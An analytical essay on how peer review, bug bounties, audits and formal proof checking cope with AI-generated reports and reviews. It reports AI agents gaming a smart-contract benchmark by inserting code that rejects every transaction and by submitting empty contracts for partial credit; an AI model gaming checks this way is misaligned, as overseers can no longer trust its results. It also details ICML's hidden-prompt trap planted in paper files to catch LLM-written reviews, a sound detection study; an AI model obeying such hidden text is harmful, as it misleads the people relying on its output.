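Penalties for simple neglect were rare at first. In 2025 NeurIPS rejected 11 papers because it had confirmed that a co-author of each was a grossly negligent reviewer. It also allowed organisers to withhold the reviews of an author's paper until that author had delivered the reviews they owed. This second measure seems better proportioned, because it only delays the reviews for co-authors and it takes effect when people most want to see their reviews.

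### ICML's hidden phrases

ICML's enforcement in 2026 was much harsher. Researchers in its community disagree about whether reviewers should use large language models (LLMs), so the conference had two rules. Policy A banned LLMs, while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper. According to ICML's *LLM Policy*, the conference matched each submission with compatible reviewers and told each reviewer which rule to follow. No reviewer who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A.

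*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes how the organisers then checked for LLM-written reviews. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the file, invisible to a human reader, to use both in the review. A reviewer who gave the file to an LLM and pasted in its answer would unknowingly submit the phrases. The chance of drawing any particular pair is below one in ten billion, so an honest review would almost never contain both. A person also read every flagged review, in case the reviewer had merely mentioned finding the hidden text. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of even one false accusation among all the Policy A reviews at 0.0001.

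ICML found that 506 reviewers had written 795 reviews that broke Policy A. It deleted these reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. It also removed 51 reviewers who had used an LLM for more than half of their reviews.

Accounts differ on how many reviewers the 497 rejected papers belonged to. The first version of the ICML post said 506, which is the total number of reviewers caught. According to a correction on 26 March, the papers belonged to 398 reciprocal reviewers, and the other 108 people caught were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission.

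The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews at the conference, but that total includes reviews under Policy B, where the trap led to no penalties. The share of Policy A reviews that broke the rule must therefore be higher than 1%. The trap also caught only the most careless reviewers. In tests it worked on more than 80% of attempts with most models, but reviewers could avoid it by rewriting the answer or removing the hidden text, and the method was public for almost the entire review period.

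Hundreds of researchers agreed to a ban they could have avoided, then broke it to save a few hours, risking papers that may have taken months to write. Presumably most of them thought nobody would find out. As with the pollution audits in Gujarat, a severe penalty does little to deter people who don't expect to be checked.

The penalty created its own problems. Co-authors lost papers for one colleague's conduct. Area chairs had to replace the deleted reviews late in the process, and Agarwal and colleagues expected some of the punished reviewers to stop responding. Some rejected papers already had a full set of reviews. If all 497 had received three each, ICML would have discarded nearly 1,500 reviews, most of them presumably honest, to punish misconduct in 795.

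ICML punished a broken promise and did not judge the quality of the reviews. Reciprocal reviewing had provided a reviewer for each of these papers, but it could not ensure that the reviewer did the work personally.

### One ICLR review in five

The estimated share of AI-written reviews was far higher at ICLR 2026. After Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, became suspicious of reviews he had received, the AI-detection company Pangram analysed all of the conference's roughly 75,800 reviews. It classified 21% (about 15,900) as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half.

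Pangram sells AI detection, so it gains from striking results, but it did test its method on reviews from before capable language models were common. Among more than 10,000 reviews from the 2022 conference, it marked none as fully AI-generated and 12 as edited by AI. Since it wrongly marked none as fully AI-generated, the true rate of that error for such text is very probably below 0.03%. That is about 23 reviews out of 75,800, too few to explain the 21%.

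Reviews in which a person formed the judgement and an AI wrote the sentences are harder to classify. The 2022 reviews include almost none of these, so they don't show how the detector would label them. If the detector counts many of them as fully AI-generated, fewer than 21% of reviews lack any human judgement.

ICLR allowed such help but required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of an LLM and held them responsible for the result. It is unclear how many of the 15,900 reviews came with a disclosure, so the 21% measures AI writing rather than rule-breaking. ICML's 1% counts only the reviews its trap caught under a complete ban, so the two percentages measure different things.

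Pangram also found that fully AI-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.4, compared with 4.1 for human-written ones. Plagiarism Today points out that an author who gets a favourable AI review has little reason to report it. ICLR (2025) had asked authors who received reviews with invented references or false claims to send the evidence confidentially to the area chairs. That process is more likely to expose hostile reviews than generous ones that overlook errors.

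ICLR then ran two detectors of its own and told area chairs which reviews both classified as entirely AI-generated. The chairs treated this as one sign of low quality, as they would an unusually short review. Reviewers who repeatedly wrote poor reviews lost their place in the pool. This approach is gentler than ICML's and focuses more on review quality, but it leaves the final judgement to area chairs who are already short of time.

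Current models may find errors that a tired reviewer would miss, but when AI-written reviews are undeclared, the area chair believes that several experts have read the paper independently. If 21% of reviews were AI-generated and they were spread randomly across papers, about one in five papers with four reviews would have at least two of them. Reviews from the same model are likely to miss the same errors, so two may be worth little more than one, and the chair can't allow for that without knowing where they came from.

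### Limiting how much people submit

If reviewers are hard to find and supervise, another option is to give them fewer papers. AI has made this more attractive because it helps people produce papers as well as reviews. NeurIPS found that 273 of the 969 submissions to its 2026 position paper track (28%) got the highest possible score from Pangram's detector. That score means the detector found AI-generated text in every part of the paper, though an AI may not have written every word.

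Checking whether papers' references existed took a fair amount of experts' time at ICLR, even though the task is mechanical and easy in principle. ICLR used software to find nonexistent references, but the software raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign paper's title into English. At least three people therefore examined each flagged paper before ICLR rejected it.

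ICML is targeting what it calls "thinly sliced contributions", a large number of papers with small variations on one theme. Under its 2026 rules, everything an author submits to the conference counts as prior work. Authors must cite and discuss their related submissions in each paper, and include anonymous copies so that reviewers can compare them. If authors break the rule, ICML can reject every paper by everyone involved, even a senior researcher who didn't know about the problem.

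That gives lab heads a strong reason to look at what their students submit, which moves some of the checking to people who know the work. But reviewers must now decide whether two papers are different enough, and may have to read both to do it. The boundary is also unclear, since a series of small, careful studies can look like slicing.

ICLR's limits for 2027 are simpler to apply. A person may appear on at most 20 submissions, and may submit only one paper that has no author qualified to be a reciprocal reviewer. ICLR also still publishes authors' names at the end of the process, even for rejected papers, so authors risk their reputation on every paper they submit.

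The limit of 20 will hardly reduce the total, because fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026. ICLR admits that a much lower limit would be defensible, but worried about junior researchers who can't control how many papers their supervisor joins.

The limit on papers without a qualified reviewer affects more people. According to ICLR's post on the new rules, about 40% of these papers in 2026 came from authors who submitted more than one of them. If each such author had exactly two, the limit would have removed about 780 papers, or 4% of all submissions. However many each had, it could not have removed more than 8%. That is a small reduction for a conference that had just grown by 68%, though ICLR expects many more such papers in 2027.

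The papers it removes are at least likely to be weaker than average. Before full review, ICLR rejected a quarter of the 2026 papers that had no author qualified to review. It accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee. (A quarter would be some 980 papers, more than the 779 total early rejections reported in ICLR's retrospective, so the two posts must define their figures differently.) But many of the papers without a qualified author were excellent. A newcomer with two good papers must now hold one back, and so must an established scientist from another field whose publications don't count towards qualification.

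Authors can also get around the limit by adding a qualified colleague who contributed nothing. The same colleague could be listed on 20 papers. ICLR acknowledges this risk and asks people to report such offers, but these arrangements are hard to detect because both sides benefit.

*Let Papers Flow* objects to any limit on submissions. It argues that easier research lets people publish replications, negative results and small corrections that they would not have published before, and that these make the scientific record more complete. It proposes that machines do the routine first checks and that human reviewers be reserved for difficult or important papers. The point about negative results is a good one, because a researcher allowed only one submission will probably use it for their most exciting paper. But the objection depends on how reliable the machines are. Until a conference has a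 system it trusts, every additional replication still needs human reviewers.

### Rewarding and rating reviewers

Some conferences now reward good reviewing. In 2026, ICML gave free registration to the top 25% of its reviewers. This costs much less than paying every reviewer and, unlike the $250 payment at *Critical Care Medicine*, depends on the quality of the reviews. But free registration is worth little to reviewers whose employers would have paid the fee anyway, and it gives no incentive to those with no chance of reaching the top 25%.

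Kim, Lee and Lee go further in *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards*, proposing digital badges and a reviewer impact score. These would let researchers build a visible record of good reviews, similar to their citation record and to the records bug-bounty platforms already keep. Reviewing would then count when universities hire and promote people.

A record of this kind requires somebody to judge the reviews, and Kim and colleagues propose that authors rate the reviews of their own papers. To reduce the risk that authors will punish criticism, the rating would have two stages. Authors would first rate the parts of a review that show whether the reviewer understood the paper, before seeing the weaknesses the reviewer lists and the score.

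Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, asked authors, reviewers and area chairs at NeurIPS 2022 to rate reviews. Authors gave higher ratings to reviews that recommended accepting their papers, even after the study allowed for differences in quality and length. In a randomised experiment within the study, participants also preferred reviews that the researchers had padded with empty text. Pangram found that AI-generated reviews at ICLR were both longer and more generous than human ones, so a system that rewards reviewers based on authors' ratings might well favour those who did the least work. Hiding the score until authors have rated the review would help with the bias towards generous reviews, but not with the bias towards padded ones.

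ICML uses authors' opinions in a more limited way. It asks authors with several submissions to rank their own papers, and when the reviewers' scores differ greatly from the ranking, it suggests that the area chair look more closely. Authors can't improve all of their papers' chances at once, because moving one up means moving another down. The ranking takes them only minutes. However, it provides no information when an author submits only one paper, and authors may be wrong about which of their papers is best.

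Area chairs would judge reviews more fairly than authors would, since they have no paper at stake and can compare several reviews of the same work. But a chair with 16 papers and four reviews of each would have 64 reviews to rate, on top of work that already takes up weekends.

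## How the markets differ in price, filters and failure

Conference reviewers, curl's maintainers and the auditors of English councils all ran short of time, but they gave up different things to cope.

| Market | Who pays | What the payment buys | Who suffers from a miss | What ran short | What gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| curl | A shared fund until January 2026, then nobody | Valid reports | Users | Maintainers' time | Rewards, new features and a month of reports |
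| Company bug bounties | The software's owner | The first valid report of each flaw | The owner and its customers | Time for triage | Prices of routine findings, access for newcomers |
| Smart-contract contests | The protocol's developers | Valid findings before a deadline | Mostly depositors | Probably sponsors' money | The best-known platform closed |
| US company audits | The audited company | An opinion the law requires | Investors | Hours within the agreed fee | Depth of testing |
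| English council audits | The council, at centrally set fees | An opinion the law requires | Residents | Experienced auditors | Deadlines, then assurance |
| Machine-learning conferences | Nobody | Reviews, which authors owe in return for submitting | Researchers who rely on the paper | Expert reviewers | Care and independence |

Checkers mostly seem to have sacrificed whatever they could without being punished. The accounting regulator could fine the auditors of English councils for poor work but not for lateness, so audits ran late. When the government set a final date, many auditors met it by giving no assurance. Conferences have fixed deadlines and rarely inspect reviewers' work, and some reviewers let an AI write their reviews. Six markets are too few to establish a rule, and each case has other possible explanations.

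When the law requires a check, it is more likely to continue in name only, because the buyer can't stop buying it. BF Borgers' clients filed accounts with audit opinions that no real audit supported, and English councils published accounts on which their auditors had declined to give an opinion. The owner of a bug bounty, by contrast, can lower its rewards or close it. But required checks don't always become less thorough. Deficiency rates at US company auditors halved in two years, although a more lenient regulator may explain part of that.

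Bug bounties attract reports by paying for them, but the people who check the reports seldom get any of the money. Apache Software Foundation's *huntr.com discontinued* describes an extreme case. The bounty platform huntr offered rewards for flaws in some of the foundation's free software, and the foundation had to deal with the reports. The foundation stopped accepting them after their number rose sharply and their quality collapsed. At the software company Elastic, which has historically received 600 to 850 reports a year, analysts spend most of their time on reports they close as informative or not applicable.

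Valid findings can also overwhelm the people who must fix them. In April 2026 HackerOne announced that submissions had grown by 76% in a year and the share confirmed as exploitable had stayed at about 25%, while remediation had improved by only 19%. If that means 19% more repairs, customers who received and fixed 100 valid findings a year earlier would now receive 176 and fix 119. HackerOne (2026) reports that customers fix critical flaws 61% faster than two years ago, yet the backlog of valid findings has grown by 131%.

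### Why people send weak reports

A simple model shows when a weak report is worth sending. Let *B* be the reward for an accepted report, *q* the chance of acceptance, *s* the cost of preparing and sending the report, and *D* a deposit that the sender loses if the checker rejects it. Sending the report pays when

*qB* > *s* + (1 − *q*)*D*

Suppose the reward is $500, the chance of acceptance is 2%, and an AI tool writes the report for $1. Without a deposit, the sender can expect to gain $9 per report, which is 2% of $500 minus the $1 cost. A thousand such reports would earn the sender about $9,000, and roughly 980 of them would be worthless. At half an hour each, reviewers would spend 490 hours rejecting them, but the sender has no need to account for that time.

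A deposit of about $9.20 removes the gain, because the sender loses it 98% of the time. A careful reporter whose reports have a 50% chance of acceptance loses an average of $4.60 in deposits per report, less than 2% of the $250 they can expect in rewards.

The cost of preparing a report may matter more than the reward. When Google raised the average payment in its main bounty programme from about $1,500 to $4,200 in 2024, the number of newcomers stayed about the same. At the higher payment, a report with a 2% chance of acceptance is worth $84 on average. If a convincing false report took four hours to write at that time, at $50 an hour, it cost $200, so sending one still lost money. If an AI can now write one for $1, sending it would be profitable even at the old payment, when a report was worth about $30 on average.

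In the model, senders decide whether to submit a report based on the chance of success they believe it has. If an AI wrongly convinces someone that a report has a 50% chance, that person will send it despite a $9.20 deposit, and it would take a deposit of almost $500 to deter them. If AI misled many of curl's reporters in 2025, as Stenberg thinks, a small deposit would have stopped them only after they had lost it a few times.

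### When the reward isn't money

*The pressure*, a post Stenberg wrote some months after curl's cash rewards ended, says that reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate. If *B* were only cash, the model would predict no reports at all, so *B* must include something else.

Public credit is one likely reason people report vulnerabilities without being paid. curl names the people who find its vulnerabilities, and a researcher or security company can show that record to employers and customers. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* notes that some programmes pay no money and rely on reputation. Other people want the flaw fixed.

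If credit is worth only $20 to a sender and a report costs $1, sending it pays when the chance of acceptance is above 5%. On average, a sender with a 2% chance loses money and one with a 15% chance gains $2 per report. Removing the cash could discourage the weakest senders even as better tools bring in many more people with a reasonable chance. This fits curl, where the number of reports and the share of valid ones both rose. It also fits Google's open-source programme, which still paid and received mostly invalid submissions. But the tools improved at about the same time as curl stopped paying, so the model is only a plausible account of how the two changes worked together.

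Some senders may benefit even when the checker rejects their report. Bugcrowd, a competitor of HackerOne, has seen attempts to train AI systems on its feedback. Lowering the reward may not deter these senders, because even a rejection gives them useful data. A deposit would deter them, because they would have to pay for each answer.

### Deposits and fees

Bram Cohen, the creator of BitTorrent, wrote *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits* after his company had spent a lot of engineering time on worthless reports. He suggests a deposit of about $100, refunded to anyone who made an honest mistake. He accepts that this breaks with bug bounty tradition, and that swindlers could invite reports on a fake project full of flaws, keep the deposits and never pay a reward.

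A few organisations already charge for submissions. Some bounties on Cantina require researchers to keep a minimum balance in their account (*Deposits for Bounty Submissions*). Jump Crypto charges for reports on Firedancer, its software for running the Solana blockchain (吳, 2026, *AI垃圾訊息攪局 Jump Crypto對Firedancer漏洞報告開徵1 SOL提報費*). The Ethereum Foundation requires a small payment in the Ethereum blockchain's currency. IJCAI-ECAI, a large AI conference, introduced a charge for papers in its *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025).

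| | Charge | When the sender avoids it | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantina | Varies, with $10 and $100 as examples | The report is valid or an honest mistake | The platform |
| Firedancer | 1 SOL, about $100 | Never | Nowhere, because the payment destroys it |
| Ethereum Foundation | A small amount of ether | Never | Nowhere, because the payment destroys it |
| IJCAI-ECAI 2026 | $100 per paper | No author has another submission | Benefits for reviewers |

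A refundable deposit costs good reporters less than a nonrefundable fee. In the earlier example, a fee would have to be $9 to deter the sender with a 2% chance. The careful reporter would then pay $9 for every report, about twice what the deposit would cost them on average.

Cantina spares good reporters further by refunding the deposit on legitimate reports that turn out to be wrong. If Cantina judged only half of a careless sender's rejected reports to be spam, the deposit would have to double to about $18.40 to have the same effect. At that deposit, a careful reporter would lose about 46 cents per report on average if Cantina judged one in twenty of their rejected reports to be spam. But someone must decide whether each mistake was honest, and the sender has a reason to argue. Cohen would switch to a plain fee if those arguments took up too much time.

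Jump Crypto and the Ethereum Foundation destroy the fee, which removes the profit from the swindle Cohen describes but also means the fee pays for none of the checking. At $50 an hour, Firedancer's $100 would have paid for two hours of an engineer's time.

Jump Crypto introduced its fee after a $1 million audit contest in April and May. The contest drew 809 reports from 162 researchers, and engineers identified 127 separate security problems. At one point, 299 reports were waiting. Ishan Bhatt, a researcher at the company, said that AI had made bugs cheap to find but that judging them was still expensive. The company also limited each report to 3,000 characters.

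Nearly half of the valid reports were duplicates, which suggests that about 30% of all reports were valid and about 16% described a new problem. The new fee applies to duplicates too, so if later reports followed the same pattern, researchers would pay about $640 for every new problem they found. A researcher who is right nine times out of ten but first only one time in five has an 18% chance of a reward. The fee therefore also penalizes researchers for being slow, however careful they are.

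A flat fee is also a poor deterrent when rewards are very large. With a $100 fee and $1 in preparation costs, a report competing for a $500 reward is worth sending only if it has at least a 20% chance of earning it. For Firedancer's top reward of $300,000, a chance of about one in 3,000 is enough. Charging more for reports that claim a more serious flaw would address this and also discourage exaggeration, which is one of Cantina's stated aims. But people who had found something important would then have to pay the most.

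The fee's effect on Firedancer will be hard to measure, because Jump Crypto simultaneously doubled most rewards until 20 November. In the model, doubling the reward roughly halves the minimum chance of acceptance that makes a report worth sending, so the higher rewards partly offset the fee. The Ethereum Foundation still warns on its submission form that replies are slow because of a large increase in reports, but this doesn't show how many more it would have received without the payment.

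Many economics and finance journals have for decades charged authors to submit papers, which can discourage weak submissions. Slow decisions can also discourage them, since authors generally may not send a paper to a second journal while they wait. IJCAI-ECAI exempts a paper from its submission fee if none of the paper's authors appears on any other submission. A researcher with one paper therefore usually pays nothing, but a student with one paper loses the exemption if the supervisor is on another. A professor with ten papers has to pay the fee or find someone else to pay it.

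IJCAI-ECAI spends the money on its reviewers, which is unusual. Those who meet its standards receive gold, silver or bronze benefits, including cheaper registration. But $100 spread over three reviews of six hours each is less than $6 an hour, and exempt papers bring in nothing. The organisers promised to assess the results before deciding on changes.

Any charge tends to exclude people with little money or no access to the required payment method. A $100 deposit may be trivial to a security company but a week's pay to a student in a poor country. Refunds don't fully solve this, because someone with ten reports waiting would have $1,000 tied up, possibly for weeks, if each report needed a separate deposit.

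### Reputation thresholds and identity checks

A reputation threshold screens people by their past reports instead of requiring money. HackerOne's "signal" requirement, for example, limits who may submit based on their balance of valid and invalid reports. *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020) says that this requirement and a limit on reports per person have had some success, citing research from 2016. That research predates AI tools that can write a detailed report in seconds.

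Sherlock lets people without a record take part but withholds their payment. According to a reader's comment under Cohen's post, a researcher needs at least two valid findings, and more than 20% of their submissions must be valid. Someone who sends 50 reports and gets one accepted therefore earns nothing, which removes the $9 gain in the earlier example. The platform must still read the reports, at least until the sender gives up. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* describes a stricter rule in HackerOne's programme for Node.js, which blocks new researchers with no signal from submitting. That saves the most time but excludes every newcomer, however good their first finding is.

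Whether a platform counts invalid reports in a row or in total also matters. Bugcrowd reviews accounts after ten invalid reports in a row, and may suspend them for 30 days if it finds unchecked AI output. If each report has a 2% chance of being accepted, the chance that a sender's first ten are all invalid is 82%. For a careful reporter whose reports each have a 50% chance, it is about one in a thousand. Counting ten invalid reports in total is a much cruder test, because the careful reporter would reach that number after about 20 reports. Bugcrowd originally asked only for proof of identity when a sender reached ten in total, and this milder response seems reasonable.

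Senders can get around reputation penalties. On HackerOne, a reporter can close a bad report as "not applicable" without losing reputation. The security company Socket describes someone doing this with an AI-generated report after the maintainers had already spent time on it. People can also abandon a damaged account and open another.

Both large platforms therefore now require proof of identity before anyone can report to a paid programme. Bugcrowd announced the rule for May, after seeing people use several accounts to avoid its penalties. HackerOne phased in its own between July and September, according to *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026). The third quarter was still HackerOne's busiest ever, with 130% more reports than a year earlier and 22% more than in the second quarter, though volume might have grown even faster without the checks. Lee, who runs the platform's operations, says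 the share of useful reports is improving, but HackerOne also changed other settings and began closing some reports automatically, so identity checks may not explain the improvement. The checks also exclude people who need to stay anonymous, and researchers in countries where the platform can't or won't verify them.

Neither platform requires identity checks for programmes that pay nothing. This gives newcomers somewhere to build a record, but it gives the least protection to organisations that have no money for rewards and often none for triage. curl, which returned to HackerOne without a bounty, is presumably one of them. People shut out of one programme may turn to another. The Apache Software Foundation suspected that the closure of other bounties had contributed to its flood of reports from huntr.

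### Caps and demands for proof

A cap limits how many reports one person can send. Immunefi allows a newly registered researcher one report every 24 hours until one of their reports is paid. Bugcrowd limits how many unresolved reports an account with poor results can have at once, so such an account can send fewer new reports when Bugcrowd's staff fall behind. Weak reports can still be profitable under a cap, but at one report a day, someone who gains $9 from each makes $9 a day instead of $450 from fifty. A cap also gives people a reason to send their best finding first. Caps mainly hurt productive newcomers, because someone else may report a flaw first while they wait.

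Limits on submissions per person work badly when the number of people submitting is growing. Firedancer's contest received an average of only five reports per researcher. A limit of four each would have removed a fifth of the reports if everyone had sent five, and far more if a few people had sent most of them. ICLR's limit of 20 papers per person is too high to affect many authors.

Requiring a working demonstration raises *s*, the cost of preparing a report. If that cost rises from $1 to $20, a 2% chance at $500 is no longer worth pursuing. The Ethereum Foundation requires researchers to reproduce most flaws on a small test network. It rejects tests of a single piece of code because the rest of the system might have stopped the attack. It discards reports without a suitable demonstration and doesn't reply to them.

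AI can write the demonstration too, which again reduces the effort of submitting a report. A commenter on Cohen's post, who had been through a contest with hundreds of reports and only a few valid findings, found AI-written simulations hard to follow and disprove. Demanding proof can also exclude people with a real finding. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* describes how the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys. Triage staff asked for evidence that GitGuardian could have obtained only by carrying out an attack, then closed the reports without a reward.

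### Invitations and compulsory reviewing

Invitation-only programmes avoid most of this because the owner chooses who may report. Lee says the rise in AI-driven reports has affected public programmes more than private ones. Other differences between the two may contribute, but fewer senders should mean fewer reports. Invitation-only programmes shut out people without a record, which also hurts the owner when one of them finds something serious. They also depend on open programmes elsewhere, where researchers earn the records that get them invited. GitHub runs both tiers itself, so it still has to check newcomers' reports but pays less for them.

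Unlike all these filters, compulsory reviewing at conferences adds reviewers. It also makes submitting more work, since an author who must write four reviews at about six hours each spends three working days on them. That may deter someone from submitting a speculative paper, but only if the duty grows with the number of papers. At ICML, an author with four papers and one with ten may have to do the same amount of reviewing, provided their co-authors supply the other reviewers. The rule is hardest on people outside the field, who may have no qualified co-author to nominate.

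A similar rule for bug reports would require people who submit them to help check other people's. This could increase the number of reports that get triaged, but security reports are confidential, and a project probably wouldn't want to show an unfixed flaw to a stranger. Duplicates are also common, so the person checking a report might be competing for the same reward.

### When a filter costs more than it saves

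Most filters discourage some good reporters but no attackers, since attackers don't send reports. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* presents a mathematical model of this difference, in which researchers and attackers race to find the same serious flaws. A researcher joins only if the expected gain is worth the trouble of taking part, including deposits, identity checks and demands for proof. When the trouble increases, some researchers leave and attackers find more of the flaws first. The company saves on triage and rewards but suffers more break-ins.

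In the paper's main example, stricter rules reduce the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. The rules raise the company's total costs by 9% if triage is free, but save it money overall if triage is expensive enough. If a break-in does a little over three times as much harm, the same rules cost a company with free triage about nine times as much. Strict filters are therefore riskiest for companies such as banks, where a single missed flaw could be extremely expensive.

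The damage could be hard to notice. With fewer competitors, each remaining researcher's chance of being first to a given flaw rises from 1.7% to 2.3%. A platform that judged its rules by how often its active researchers succeed would see an improvement, even though researchers as a group were finding fewer flaws.

These figures are illustrations, not estimates from real programmes. The model leaves out worthless reports, which are the main reason for having filters, so it shows the harm a filter may do but not its main benefit. It also assumes that researchers and attackers look for the same flaws. If they mostly look for different ones, losing researchers helps attackers less. A company that can freely change its rewards gains nothing from the rules in the main example, because it can reduce the number of reports by paying less.

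By the paper's cautious test, a filter has certainly helped a company if the money saved on triage and rewards is greater than the cost of a break-in times the number of valid serious reports lost. Suppose a company saves $60,000 and receives two fewer such reports. If a break-in would cost $20,000, the filter has helped. If it would cost $1 million, the test is inconclusive, because attackers might never have found those two flaws. Waiting to count break-ins is hardly practical, since in the main example a company would need to observe about 112 of them to detect the rise in attacks, but only about 13 valid reports to detect the fall in reports.

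Under the model, a filter should remove worthless reports without deterring the people who send good ones. It would have to judge the reports themselves, with little effort and few wrongful rejections, because rejecting a valid finding also penalises the researcher for taking part.

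## How far checking can be automated

A machine that could judge reports on their merits would solve much of the problem with filters. How far people can rely on it depends on the question it has to answer. A computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid. It can also run a test that shows a flaw exists, but passing tests don't rule out other flaws. An AI's opinion of a contract or a research paper may well be right, but somebody has to measure how often such opinions are right.

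### Checking 17 million lines of proof

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Someone reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to finish it. The people who maintain and use Lean certified it as correct the next day.

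Every step of a Lean proof must follow from earlier steps by fixed logical rules, and a program called the kernel checks each one. It makes no difference whether the author was careful. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four conditions that the proof met:

- The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people tried it and got the same result.
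- The theorem it proves is exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

The extra checkers matter because a kernel can have bugs, and Lean's kernel had one that put its reliability in doubt. Two of the extra checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound.

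*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one checker accepted the whole proof in under four minutes on a large machine, while another took 28 minutes. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a tool built on the same family of AI that had found the proof. This is not worrying, because the verdicts came from ordinary programs rather than from the AI, and anyone whose computer has enough memory can run those programs again.

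Formal proofs also take much less work to write than they used to. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, took 20 work-years of human labor, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can verify their own results.

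### What people must still check in a proof

The kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. This was easy to check for the Riemann hypothesis because the statement takes only one line in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. According to that line, if the zeta function equals zero at a number, and the number is neither a negative even number nor 1, then its real part is ½. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described a formal statement of the hypothesis in a journal 16 months before the proof appeared, so nobody had tailored it to fit the proof.

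Even a short statement can contain an error. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In this version, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. This is false in Lean because its natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

People would notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is accidentally too easy to prove is more dangerous. For example, any claim about all numbers that are both even and odd is true, because there are no such numbers. The kernel would accept the proof, and only a reader who understood the statement would notice that the proof was worthless.

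Some statements are too long to read quickly in this way. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous result in algebra. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the most intricate ones.

A Lean file can also prove less than the paper it comes with. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who assumed so would be wrong about one time in eight. Lean code would still have been useful for three papers in the release that lacked it. Their authors have since retracted them because of a sign error, which is the sort of mistake Lean's kernel catches.

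In software, a proof may also be about a model of the program rather than the program itself. For the Trail of Bits audit that Dahlgren describes, AI agents wrote a Lean model of a virtual machine, a program that runs other programs, and then produced 95 machine-checked proofs about a large part of its core library. If the model differs from the real machine, the machine can still be wrong even though the proofs are valid.

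Amazon's cloud business, AWS, narrows this gap for Cedar, its language for deciding who may access what. According to the Lean project's website, AWS proves security properties of a model and then compares the model's behaviour with the production code's. The comparison is a test, so it covers only the cases AWS tries.

### What a test can settle

A working reproducer, which many reports to curl now include, is very good evidence that a flaw is real, but a passing test is much weaker evidence that a program is sound. If a program fails on one input in a million, 1,000 random tests have about a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, and an attacker who chooses inputs deliberately may find it much sooner.

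A test can also reward the wrong thing. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to repair 94 smart contracts that attackers had exploited. A repair had to stop the original attack and still allow earlier legitimate transactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped the attack in 98.9% of cases but met both conditions in only 1.1%, because most of its repairs broke the contract for ordinary users. If the test had checked only the first condition, Gemini would have ranked first by a wide margin. The best agent met both conditions in 23.4% of cases.

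During development, agents also inserted a command that rejected every transaction. An earlier version of the benchmark gave partial credit for attack code that compiled, and agents earned it by submitting empty contracts. An agent trying to pass a test will find whatever the test leaves out, so people have to think carefully about what to include.

### EVMbench and its re-evaluation

Finding all the flaws in a piece of code is a matter of judgement, because no test can confirm that the list is complete. OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec released EVMbench in February 2026 to measure how well AI agents do this. It contains 120 flaws from 40 Code4rena contests. Agents have to find the flaws, repair them or exploit them in an isolated copy. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) reports that the best of the original 14 set-ups found 45.6% of the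 flaws.

Peng and colleagues reran the test with 26 set-ups. They also tried some of them on 22 real thefts from after mid-February 2026, which the models could not have seen in training. Later studies used newer models:

| When | What the agents searched for | Found by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | EVMbench's 120 flaws | 45.6% |
| March 2026 | The same 120 flaws | 47.5% |
| March 2026 | The flaws behind 22 recent thefts | 65% |
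| Mid-2026 | EVMbench's 120 flaws | 65.8% |
| Mid-2026 | The same 120 flaws, with written audit guides | 80.8% |
| October 2026 | 22 serious bugs from six Dedaub audits | 60% |

The best score hardly changed in the first re-evaluation, but the ranking of the models did. One reason was the choice of model version, since Gemini 3 Pro found 16.7% of the flaws and its successor found 35%. The software that connects a model to its tools also changed the same model's score by up to five percentage points. Most set-ups ran only once, so some of the differences are probably due to chance.

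Memorisation may also have inflated the scores, since about 36 of the 40 contests ended before August 2025 and their reports were public. However, the best agent did better on the recent thefts, which it can't have memorised. This is some evidence of real skill, though those flaws may have been easier to find. The sample was also small, so the result of 13 out of 20 graded thefts is consistent with a true rate from about 43% to 82%.

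EVMbench's answer key may contain errors. The audit firm OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed a subset and judged that four of the listed flaws could not be exploited. The demonstration of one depended on a number wrapping around to a huge value when it fell below zero, but the contract used a newer version of its programming language, which cancels the transaction instead. An agent that correctly ignored this supposed flaw would have lost a point.

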